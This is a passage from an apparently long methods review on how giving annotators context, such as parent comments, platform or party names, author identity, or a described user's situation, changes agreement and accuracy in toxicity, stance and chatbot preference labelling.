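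The gain can be much larger on items that people have already found confusing. In *Why They Link*, Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2026) asked five crowdworkers why a tweet's author had included a link, such as to share news, promote something or support an argument. They then took 83 replies that workers had found unclear, or on which no purpose had won three votes, and had them labelled again with the tweet each one answered. When they could see that tweet, the same five workers reached a majority on 80% of the replies, and five new workers on 78%.

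The improvement appeared with new workers, so it didn't depend on having seen the tweets before. But Lan and colleagues had selected replies that had no majority label, and some would have reached one on a second attempt without any context. The true gain from context is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks, though they did not test how much smaller. Three votes out of five is also a modest standard. For example, one tweet went from a three-way split to three votes for conversation and two for offering help.

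Showing annotators the thread doesn't guarantee high agreement. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of comments labelled in context, reached kappas between 0.32 and 0.60 for toxicity. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier Reddit dataset whose annotators could see whole conversations and reached only 0.267.

### Relevance and usefulness

The study of film recommendations shows most clearly that context can raise or lower consistency. Siro and colleagues took 40 dialogues in which one person asks for a film and another recommends one. They varied how much of the earlier dialogue workers saw, or replaced it with something shorter, and had three workers judge the same response from each dialogue under every condition. Some workers judged whether the film was relevant to what the user had asked for. Others rated how useful the response was to the user on a three-point scale, and could also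 see the user's next message.

| Shown with the current exchange | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier dialogue | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier dialogue | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Relevance depends on what the user asked for. A horror film, for example, is not relevant if the user asked for a comedy. Users in these dialogues tended to say what they wanted near the beginning, so workers who couldn't see that far back had to guess. Showing workers more of the dialogue made them more likely to see the request, and agreement rose.

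For usefulness, workers had a strong clue from the start, because the user's next message often showed whether they liked the suggestion. A little history helped workers interpret that message, but the full history sometimes conflicted with it. For example, the recommender might suggest a film that the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user might answer that they would watch it. One worker could call the response useful because of the answer, and another could call it useless because of the history. The full dialogue gave them two reasonable grounds for a judgement but no rule for choosing between them. Telling workers in the task brief which should count would probably improve agreement more than cutting the dialogue.

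With only 40 dialogues, any of these kappas could easily be off by 0.15, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.56 may be chance. The explanation for the fall is more convincing than the statistical evidence for it. Agreement within each group also doesn't mean that the groups agree with each other. Workers who saw no history and workers who saw all of it gave the same usefulness label to only about 15% of the responses, fewer than if they had picked labels at random.

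The condition with the highest agreement on both questions was also one of the easiest to produce. A simple program searched for phrases such as "looking for" or "recommend me" and copied out the user's first request. This worked because users in this collection seldom changed what they wanted. If a user had started with comedies and moved on to thrillers, every worker would have seen the wrong request, and they might have agreed just as well. Siro and colleagues suspect that the label workers agreed on in this condition was not always the most accurate.

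GPT-4's summaries did little better than showing no surrounding text for relevance, and no better for usefulness. Workers complained that the summaries lost the user's emotion, and some summaries were inaccurate. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but a designer who uses them still has to check that the summary keeps the fact the label depends on. The section "Giving preference annotators the user's situation and goal" covers similar questions that arise when annotators who compare chatbot answers are told about the user.

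### Context as a source of disagreement

People sometimes agree because they know so little that they all fall back on the same assumption. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that context increased disagreement about what follows from a text, although they had expected the opposite. They made 300 pairs of related words and asked crowdworkers how likely one thing was to be true given another. Some workers saw only the two words, some saw them in a pair of sentences, and some also saw the paragraph that the first sentence came from.

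The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. When workers saw only "boating" and "picnicking", they mostly thought someone who was boating might or might not be picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boats on a particular canal, one group ruled out picnicking and a smaller group stayed neutral.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that most people share a conventional reading of isolated words, but that they differ when reading a paragraph because they think about what the writer meant and what they know about the subject, such as canals.

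Reading a paragraph is also more tiring than reading two words, and tired workers give more scattered answers. To distinguish fatigue from real differences of interpretation, the researchers measured how much better the ratings fitted several clusters than a single one, since carelessness should spread answers out without dividing people into groups. The measure rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but barely changed for paragraphs (0.22). So showing sentences instead of words seems to have produced real differences of interpretation, but fatigue could explain much of the extra variance from paragraphs.

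*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how members of a group and outsiders judge the toxicity of posts about that group. Three members and three outsiders rated each of 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. The two sides disagreed about 27.5% of the posts. The researchers also had GPT-4o write a previous comment and a follow-up for each post, in one harmful and one benign version.

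The added comments reduced disagreement between members and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for posts about the other six groups. On average, the increase came mainly from outsiders missing harm that members saw. The labels also shifted towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and away from toxic for posts about the other five groups.

Because these posts had never been part of a conversation, adding invented comments created new items to judge rather than restoring missing facts. If a post claims that all Asians love kung fu films and a reply says that kung fu films are amazing, an outsider might see friendly chat, while an Asian reader might see two people sharing a stereotype. Real threads can have the same effect when the replies contain attitudes of their own, but the results from Suvarna and colleagues are a poor guide to how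 often this happens.

### Context that goes unread

Before their main experiment, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing workers more of the preceding conversation, but workers tended to ignore it. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment and also asked whether it was less, more or equally toxic. To answer, workers had to at least glance at the parent. But workers with context were now comparing the toxicity of two comments while the others judged one, and the comparison itself could have changed their labels.

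Yu and colleagues used a timer instead. Workers saw the parent first, waited up to a few seconds, depending on its length, before they could reveal the comment, and then waited again before they could submit. This doesn't require a second judgement, but workers can still wait without reading. A third option is to record what people open. The annotation tool for *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) automatically recorded when annotators used the context. Designers can use such a log to compare annotators who opened the thread with those who didn't, though people may open it mainly when a comment puzzles them.

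How much of the surrounding text annotators need to read depends on what they would have assumed without it. Suppose a comment says that "him" should have been put down years ago, and the thread shows that "him" is a dog. Without the thread, a share *g* of annotators would guess this and call the comment harmless, and the others would call it toxic. Two annotators would then give the same label with probability *g*² + (1 − *g*)².

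If half would have guessed the dog, agreement starts at 50%, and any amount of reading improves it. If only a tenth would have guessed it, agreement starts at 82%, mostly on the wrong label. Now suppose that a share *r* of annotators read the thread and get the label right. The total share with the right label becomes *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*. When *g* is below a half, agreement ends up higher than it started only if

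*r* > (1 − 2*g*) / (1 − *g*)

If *g* = 0.4, a third of the annotators have to read the thread, and if *g* = 0.1, 89% do. The thread therefore corrects labels most on comments that mislead nearly everyone, but it also lowers agreement most on those comments when only some annotators read it.

### Choosing what to show

A designer can use the same reasoning to predict the effect of context before adding it. Surrounding text should raise agreement when annotators are making different guesses about a missing fact, the text supplies that fact, and they read it. A reply on YouTube often meets these conditions, and so does a film recommendation whose relevance depends on an earlier request. If annotators already share a guess, the text may correct their labels without making them agree more. If the text mainly gives them more to weigh, such as what provoked an insult or a user's contradictory reactions,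 the designer has to give them a rule for weighing it or accept the disagreement.

This is a reason to show annotators the smallest piece of text that contains the missing fact. *ConStance* (2017) reports better labels for the political stance of tweets when annotators saw short additional context, and warns that too much would make the work slow and burdensome. A little context slows annotators only slightly. Workers in the study by Lan and colleagues took about 180 seconds per tweet when they saw the parent tweet and could click to see more of the conversation, compared with 162 seconds in the main study without the parent tweet.

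The smallest useful piece of context can be the video's title rather than the parent comment. Ljubešić and colleagues found that the most extreme label changes on YouTube, between acceptable and violent, depended more on the video's subject than on nearby replies. Showing the title would have been enough for the comment about the bomb.

If showing even short context with every item is too expensive, a designer could show it only with the items likely to need it. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict from a post alone how much its toxicity score would change when annotators saw the parent post. This is possible because some posts, such as a bare "NO!!", obviously depend on another post. They used the model to pick 250 posts out of about two million and compared them with 250 chosen at random. The scores of the selected posts changed more often, and annotators more often said that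 the parent had helped them, although the evidence for the second difference was borderline (P = 0.05).

A filter like this will miss posts that look complete but aren't. For example, an annotator who sees only "They should have put him down years ago" has no particular reason to ask for the thread. It would be safer to also show context for a random sample of the remaining items and see how many of their labels change.

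## Naming the platform, the author or the source

Project teams that can't show annotators the thread may still know which site a comment came from or who wrote it. They can add this information to the task brief in one line, but annotators can use it in two very different ways.

Annotators can treat the name of a platform, author or source as evidence of what a comment means, as with the pet owners' forum, or of local norms, such as those of a group of friends who greet each other with insults. But a name can also trigger a stereotype or a loyalty. An annotator who sees that a politician she dislikes wrote a post may find it nastier than the same words from a stranger, or assume it means what such politicians usually mean.

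A single label rarely shows whether an annotator used the source to understand the text or judged the source itself. A rough test is to check whether naming the source changes the labels of texts that are already clear. Saying that a comment came from a pet forum should greatly affect the labels for "They should have put him down years ago" and hardly affect those for "They should have put my old spaniel down years ago". If the labels for the spaniel comment change too, annotators are judging the forum.

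### A tweet's dialect and its author's race

The best-known experiment on source information concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that toxicity labels are often biased against it. A classifier trained on one widely used collection of tweets flagged 46.3% of the tweets in this dialect that people had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% for white-aligned English. A public toxicity tool scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although speakers of the dialect can mean the same thing by both.

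To see whether source information would help, the researchers had three separate sets of Mechanical Turk workers label 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each set. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect an AI system thought it was in, and the third saw the author's likely race, which the system had inferred from the dialect. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

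| | Tweet only | Dialect named | Likely race named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend someone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offends me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offends me: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

Both notes significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend someone, but only the note about race significantly reduced how often workers were offended themselves. The tests seem to treat every label as independent, although the average worker supplied dozens, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported P values suggest.

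Besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples. In the race version, workers saw sample answers in which tweets by Black authors containing such words were marked as not toxic. Workers also read that they might get less work if their answers were very different from what the researchers were looking for, which gave them a strong reason to guess what the researchers wanted. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of source information and a rule for using it. Showing workers only the words "African American English" might have a smaller effect.

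We also don't know which of the changed labels were improvements. Workers would flag fewer tweets if they understood the dialect better, or if they excused real insults because of who had written them. Sap and colleagues did not check the changed labels against the judgement of dialect speakers. They report agreement only for all three conditions together (kappa was 0.48 for offending someone and 0.30 for offending the worker), so we can't tell from the experiment whether the notes made labels more consistent.

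*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, still cites this result as evidence that part of the bias arises in annotation. But *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that naming the author's race would help with every annotator. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as racist, possibly because they recognised the dialect as Black. If so, they had already inferred the author's race, and a note confirming it might make their labels worse. The annotators' own race did not affect their ratings of these posts, contrary to what the researchers expected and to the findings that Röttger and colleagues cite.

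### Party names on manifesto sentences

Political scientists often estimate a party's position by having annotators label the sentences of its manifesto. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested whether the party's name affects the labels. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos and randomly attributed each one to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the conservative People's Party, the radical right Freedom Party or nobody. For example, a statement that "we" stand for a modern and objective immigration policy became "we Greens" when it was attributed to the Greens. Ten annotators then judged whether each statement was for immigration, against it, or neutral or unclear.

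Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, reproduce the main results. Compared with no name, the Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more favourable label by about 2.6, and the Freedom Party's name roughly halved them. If half of annotators would call an anonymous statement pro-immigration, about 72% would do so under the Greens' name and 32% under the Freedom Party's. The names of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect. (The original abstract says that annotators were *less* likely to choose the anti-immigration label for the radical right, which appears to be a slip.)

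Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's results also suggest that annotators relied on the party's name when a statement was ambiguous. This is a sensible way to interpret a phrase like "modern and objective", because a party's record is evidence of what it means, but it makes the labels a poor measure of the party's position because they partly reflect what annotators already believed. If a party changes course, as Labour did in moving towards the centre between 1987 and 1997, annotators who remember the old party may miss the change.

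Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, found a similar but slight bias in Britain. Annotators rated the same Conservative sentences as more right-wing when they knew which party had written them. The researchers therefore hid the party from their crowdworkers. They point out that averaging many workers' labels gives the right answer only if the workers are not systematically biased. Hiring more workers reduces random error but does not correct a bias they share.

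Hiding the party meant taking sentences out of their documents, which could itself have made the labels worse. To check, Benoit and colleagues had experts label 18,263 sentences from 18 manifestos in their original order. About a year later, experts labelled them again in random order, with no title and only two sentences of context on either side. The two sets of party positions correlated at 0.98, although the labels of individual sentences varied more in random order. That extra variation hardly matters when averaging hundreds of sentences per manifesto, but it would matter to a website that has to decide about each post separately.

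Asking annotators to ignore the name may not be enough. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the Austrian statements to four language models, party names shifted the models' labels more than people's, even when they told the models to disregard the party. These models are now old, and people may follow such an instruction better. On 200 statements about less divisive topics, the names of different parties had no distinct effects.

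In the same experiment, each model agreed with itself across repeated runs about equally well whichever party the statement named, so the labels shifted without becoming less stable. But alpha between GPT-4o and the human annotators was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the Freedom Party. A name can reduce agreement between annotators who rely on it to different degrees.

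### Text by a person or by an AI

Annotators increasingly judge texts that an AI may have written, and telling them who wrote a text can change their labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people pairs of short passages and asked which better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. One passage in each pair was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other was by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. Some of the labels' effect may come from respect for Queneau, whose name was on the human label. The researchers tried neutral wording only on AI judges, which favoured the human label even more strongly than people did.

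One style prohibited the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check. GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Only 12 of 31 people chose that version when it was correctly labelled, and 6 of 33 chose it when it was labelled as human, so the human label did not make people more likely to choose it. These groups are small, but a definite criterion may reduce the influence of such labels on annotators more than a request to be fair.

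In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated the quality of advice at 3.60 on average when it carried an AI label and 3.91 when it carried a human one, even though they preferred the advice that an AI had actually written. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of such labels on how creative or enjoyable people thought a very short story was. However, they divided 254 people among three conditions, which is too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one on advice, so the two results may not conflict. Their participants did think that stories with a human label had taken far longer to write, so the labels would have strongly affected answers to a question about effort.

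Annotators can still wonder about the source when they aren't told it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 230 people rated poems without being told who wrote them, then guessed whether each was by a person or an AI. It reports that people who love AI-generated art think a human made it. Their belief that a person wrote a poem may have led them to like it, or may have resulted from liking it. If annotators make different guesses while rating, hiding the source could leave some disagreement that naming it would remove.

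### Where a text came from and where the labels will go

"Platform" can mean the site a text came from or, as in the survey by Huang and colleagues, the site that will use the labels. Naming the site a text came from helps annotators understand what the writer meant. Telling them which site will use the labels is part of explaining the task's purpose, because it helps them decide how strict to be.

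The platform a text comes from and the platform where the labels will be used can call for different labels. Suppose a project takes insults from the chat of a fighting game to train a filter for a homework site. If the brief names only the game chat, annotators may accept the insults as normal banter. If it names only the homework site, they may think a child wrote "I'm going to destroy you" to a classmate. The brief needs to name both platforms and specify which one's norms apply.

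No experiment appears to have changed only the name of the platform, in either sense, so this part of the advice is untested. Epstein and colleagues told some people that Facebook would use their ratings, but told no group that a different site would.

Arhin and colleagues instead varied the standard for offensiveness, which is one thing a platform's name might convey. They labelled 100 texts from each of three toxicity datasets themselves, giving each text three labels. The first used a strict standard, under which any offensive word made a text offensive. The second used a relaxed standard that left more to the annotator's judgement. For the third, they judged whether the text would be offensive if its author belonged to the group it was about.

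The standard mattered a great deal in one dataset, where the strict and relaxed labels differed for 41 of 100 texts. The strict standard actually found fewer offensive texts there (40 against 51), probably because a cruel joke need not contain an offensive word. Agreement did not improve consistently:

| Dataset | Unanimous, strict | Unanimous, relaxed | Unanimous, written by a group member |
|---|---|---|---|
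| HateXplain | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Jigsaw | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| SBIC | 64% | 64% | 67% |

The strict standard clearly helped only on Jigsaw, where almost all the texts were harmless. In a small test of self-agreement, three of the researchers repeated 86% to 89% of their labels under these standards after at least a week, while two who gave each text a single label repeated 91%. Five people are too few to show whether the standards affect self-agreement, but nothing here suggests that a named standard makes annotators more consistent unless it also includes instructions for deciding.

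### Agreement on a stereotype

Showing annotators a party's name can raise agreement even when the texts have no political leaning. Suppose annotators label 100 neutral sentences, 50 from a left-wing party and 50 from a right-wing one. When they can't see the party, 60% call any given sentence neutral, 20% left-wing and 20% right-wing. When they can see it, 75% choose the label that fits the party's reputation, 20% choose neutral and 5% choose the opposite.

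| | Party hidden | Party shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 60% | 20% |
| Percentage agreement | 44% | 60.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 44% | 36% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |

Correcting for chance makes the misleading improvement look more convincing. When annotators see the party, they use "left-wing" and "right-wing" equally often across the batch and mostly on the same sentences, which produces a high kappa. As with the annotators who flagged every swear word, kappa doesn't reveal the shared mistake. Swapping the names would reveal it, because the labels would follow the names.

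Annotators can also share assumptions about the people a text is about. Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A project that hired only outsiders could get good agreement without detecting either tendency.

### Whether to show or hide the source

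Suppose an annotator has to decide whether the post "So many queers in the park today!" is hateful. It might have been written with delight by a gay man on his way to a Pride picnic, or with disgust by a neighbour who wants the picnic stopped. The label depends on how the writer means "queers", and the writer's identity is good evidence of that. If the project hides the writer's identity, annotators have to guess, and those who guess differently will disagree.

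Most texts don't depend on the author this much. When Arhin and colleagues imagined that a member of the group had written each text, the majority label differed from the relaxed one for at most 4 texts in 100. Reclaimed slurs, which a group has adopted for itself, are an exception, but even for these the author's identity doesn't fully determine the label. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), kappa was 0.80 when annotators judged slurs as if a member of the group had written them and 0.60 when they judged them as if an outsider had. Annotators could still find a member's post harmful, apparently because the writer was using the slur against someone else. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that people within a community differ over slurs, so knowing that the author is a member doesn't give annotators a single standard to apply.

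The author's identity is therefore worth showing for the post about the park, provided the project knows it. A statement in the author's own profile is much safer than software's guess from dialect. If the project has only an AI system's guess, letting workers mark it as wrong, as Sap and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution. The project should also explain in the brief how the author's identity affects the label, for example that calling oneself or one's friends queer is acceptable but using the word to insult someone is not.

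Benoit and colleagues give a contrasting example, the sentence "we must do all we can to make the public sector more efficient". It may suggest spending cuts if it comes from a right-wing party and shorter hospital waits if it comes from a left-wing one. An annotator who knows the party will probably understand the sentence better. But if the researcher wants to use the labels to measure how right-wing the party is, an annotator who relies on the party's reputation will record that reputation rather than evidence from the sentence. In that case, the name should stay hidden, and "unclear" may be the right label.

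The same reasoning can apply to the post about the park. If the labels will train a filter, annotators need to know who wrote it. But if a researcher wants to compare how often gay and straight users write hateful posts, labels from annotators who knew each author's sexuality will partly reflect what those annotators expected. A project that needs labels for both purposes can have one group of annotators label the posts with the source shown and another group label the same posts with it hidden, and keep the two sets of labels separate.

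## Giving preference annotators the user's situation and goal

When annotators judge a chatbot's answers, they need to think about the reader more than the author. In a typical preference comparison, an annotator sees a user's request and two answers and picks the better one. Some tasks also let her call a tie or say how much better her choice is. Annotators often disagree. In the two datasets Zhang and colleagues examined, annotators preferred different answers for 39% and 24% of pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

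Suppose a user asks "Is coffee good for you?" One answer praises coffee's antioxidants and its effect on alertness, and the other warns about blood pressure and sleep. A healthy student might prefer the first, while someone with hypertension needs the second. Annotators who don't know who is asking have to imagine someone, and they may each imagine a different person. Researchers call such a request underspecified because it omits information that affects which answer is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large project in which even trained annotators repeatedly encountered pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context, and had trouble choosing with confidence.

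In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 requests from five collections used to compare chatbots, to see how common underspecified requests are. It classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous, with some requests in several categories. Because an open-ended request doesn't always need more context, the researchers also asked three models whether more context would help them answer. All three answered yes for 1,881 requests (53%).

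### Inventing the missing user

Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing information as follow-up questions and answers, as if the chatbot had asked the user for details. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote up to ten questions for each request, with several possible answers to each. For someone making a pumpkin pie for the first time, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available.

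For each request, the researchers picked one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models rated important, which left about nine. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers, one per question. These answers describe an invented user who might have sent the request.

As a check, 251 people reviewed the questions and answer sets for 154 requests. Most reviewers considered about 76% of the questions important. They found about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. The invented details were therefore mostly sensible.

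Many of the questions were about the answer the user wanted, such as its length, format or level of detail, rather than the user's situation. Knowing the user's situation leaves annotators more to work out. An annotator who learns that the user has hypertension still has to judge which answer is safer, whereas one who learns that the user wants a bulleted list only has to look for bullets. Among the disputes that Zhang and colleagues classified, differences in length contributed to about twice as many as ambiguous requests did, so stating the desired length might settle more disputes than describing the user.

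### Agreement with and without context

The main experiment had three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the annotators saw the context. In the second, only the annotators saw it. In the third, both saw it, so the models could adapt their answers.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models on 100 requests per pair. Three people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, judged each pair of answers in each setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

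| Models compared | Nobody saw context | Annotators saw it | Annotators and models saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% (47%) | 75.0% (52%) | 76.0% (55%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% (39%) | 71.3% (48%) | 74.7% (53%) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% (48%) | 74.0% (51%) | 74.3% (53%) |

The main percentages show the share of ratings that matched the most common rating for the same pair of answers. This measure makes agreement look high, because a two-to-one split scores 67%. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published results, show how often two annotators gave the same rating. If annotators had chosen at random, calling a tie 20% of the time and favouring each answer 40% of the time, two of them would have agreed 36% of the time. Without context, annotators comparing Claude and Llama agreed only slightly more often than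 that.

Agreement rose in every row, but the only human gain that was statistically significant on its own was the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% for Claude and Llama when the models also saw the context. Those annotators judged different answers from the ones in the no-context setting, so the gain can't be credited to their extra information alone.

When only the annotators saw the context, none of the three gains was individually significant. But together they average about 4 points on the main measure, with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 7, so something about this setting probably helped a little.

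The researchers also had language models judge the answers. When only these judges saw the context, their agreement rose by 8 to 11 points, and all three gains were significant. The paper's general claim that context can significantly improve agreement is therefore based mostly on the model judges' results.

### Which model won

Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can change which model wins. Here are the numbers of human majority votes for each model, leaving out ties and cases with no majority:

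| Models compared | Nobody saw context | Annotators saw it | Annotators and models saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33–40 | 38–47 | 48–30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–30 | 39–31 | 50–22 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 33–46 | 33–45 | 43–30 |

Showing the context only to the annotators did not change which model won in any pair. GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals only when the models also saw the context and wrote new answers. Annotators may have preferred these two models because they adapted better to the invented user. The result is useful for choosing a model but is weak evidence of how context changes people's judgement of the same answers.

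Adding context affected the model judges' choices more. When only the judges saw it, GPT-4o's share of wins against Gemini rose from 39% to 54%, which reversed the result. But the instructions also changed, from saying which response was better to checking each follow-up answer and choosing the response that incorporated more of them.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the request, using coding problems and model judges that took the viewpoint of a described user, such as a beginner. From the beginner's viewpoint, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o on only 9% of the original problems, but on 94% after a model had rewritten them to suit a beginner. When the problems were reworded but not personalised, the figure was 8%. As in the human results from Malaviya and colleagues, the large reversal came when the models had new requests to answer.

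Malaviya and colleagues also found that annotators gave different reasons for their choices when they had context. They asked annotators to explain their choices and had GPT-4o sort the explanations into those about surface features, such as tone, length and formatting, and those about content, such as correctness and relevance. With context, the share about surface features fell by 5 to 7 percentage points across human and model judges. This may be because annotators who know what the user needs have less reason to rely on style, but the design of the experiment allows another explanation.

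### A checklist came with the context

Without context, annotators only had to choose a response and explain why. With context, they first had to say whether each response met each requirement in the follow-up answers. With nine requirements and two responses, that meant about 18 small judgements before the overall one.

The checklist could account for part of the rise in agreement and part of the decline in comments about style, even if learning about the user had little effect. An annotator who has just ticked seven requirements for one response and four for the other has an obvious choice and a reason for it. If the next annotator ticks roughly the same boxes, the two will agree, and both will probably mention content in their explanations. Annotators also have to read both responses closely to fill in the list.

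When one response met more requirements than the other, agreement was about 77% to 83%. This was higher than in the full set, as one would expect if annotators were counting the requirements each response met. The evidence is a little uncertain because the table presents these as human results, but its no-context row repeats the model judges' figures.

More detailed criteria can raise agreement without any information about a user, as they did in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people classified a set of texts, then classified them again using a codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Practice may explain some of this large rise, since they had seen the texts before.

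Another study gives reason to think the checklist mattered less. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders rate transcripts of conversations with recommendation systems on many separate qualities. Many of the ratings reflected a single impression of overall quality. If annotators in the coffee study did the same, they may have liked a response first and then ticked its boxes generously. The checklist would then have recorded their preference without changing it.

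*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context to rubrics (written scoring criteria) made model judges agree more with people. But only the models received the edited rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether the same edits would make people agree more with each other.

An experiment with four groups of annotators could separate the effect of knowing the user's situation from the effect of having a general checklist. All four groups would see the request and the answers. One group would get nothing else, another would also get the user's situation, a third would get a checklist covering accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the last would get both. If the checklist alone produced most of the gain in consistency, a project would not need to invent users and their situations.

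### Preferences that reverse when the user changes

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset in which the better answer in every comparison depends on the context. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all circumstances. They argue that most preferences between chatbot answers are not basic, because some fact about the user could reverse them.

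For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers and two criteria, with each criterion favouring a different answer. It then turned each criterion into a short scenario. One request was for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamin C and the history of Hawaiian pizza, which suits a student in a nutrition class. The other covers sales and supply chains, which suits a student preparing for a business competition. An annotator can't tell which answer is better without knowing which student is asking.

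The only human evidence is a small check by the researchers themselves. Without seeing the intended choice, they judged 100 comparisons with criteria and 100 with scenarios, and matched it 97% of the time with criteria and 95% with scenarios. Two people who each matched 95% of the same intended choices would agree at least 90% of the time, far more often than annotators usually do.

That result is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. GPT-4 Turbo had already filtered out comparisons where the context didn't clearly favour one answer, and some scenarios make the preferred answer almost explicit. In the business competition scenario, for example, the student wants to highlight economic benefits. The check shows that context can remove nearly all disagreement when the whole comparison depends on it, but ordinary requests also leave room for differences in taste.

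The other results come from models. Without context, the models inevitably chose the intended answer about half the time, because each answer was correct under one of the two contexts. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% accuracy with a criterion and 75% with a scenario, so it was better at applying a stated rule than at working out what a described person would need. The researchers were about equally accurate with both.

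Some models also ignored clear instructions. On one dataset, the researchers told them to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher, but a small Llama 3 model still favoured the originally preferred answer 87% of the time. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, but Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that crowdworkers can ignore context too.

Context can also shift ratings of the same answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had health and finance professionals describe hypothetical clients, then had a model rate the safety of chatbot advice on a seven-point scale. The advice scored about 5 when the model had no information about the user, but about 3 when it was given a description of a highly vulnerable user, such as one facing debt, illness and isolation together. No people rated the advice, so the study shows that context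 shifts a model's ratings but doesn't measure agreement between annotators.

### The same answers under two questions

Missing context is only one possible source of disagreement in preference data. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied how much disagreement depends on the item, the annotator and the way of asking. They took 720 items, each a conversation with two possible replies, from preference data published by Anthropic. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science labelled the items, with two students per item. The same two students rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the replies directly.

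| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two students preferred the same reply, or both had no preference | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Large disagreements (three or four points apart) | 9.8% | 13% |

Neither ratings nor direct comparisons produced clearly better agreement, although developers often assume that direct comparisons are more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that a student's ratings and direct choices showed the same preference only 60% of the time, or 88% if cases where the student had no preference under one of the two methods are counted as matches.

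The two sets of items that caused large disagreements were also mostly different. Their overlap was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where unrelated sets of these sizes would give about 0.11. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. No student answered the same question twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the question from the normal variation in a student's answers. With only two annotators per item, one careless or hesitant answer can create a large disagreement that wouldn't appear on another day. The comparison of annotators is also limited, because the students were compared only with language models of at most 8 billion parameters, not with other groups of people.

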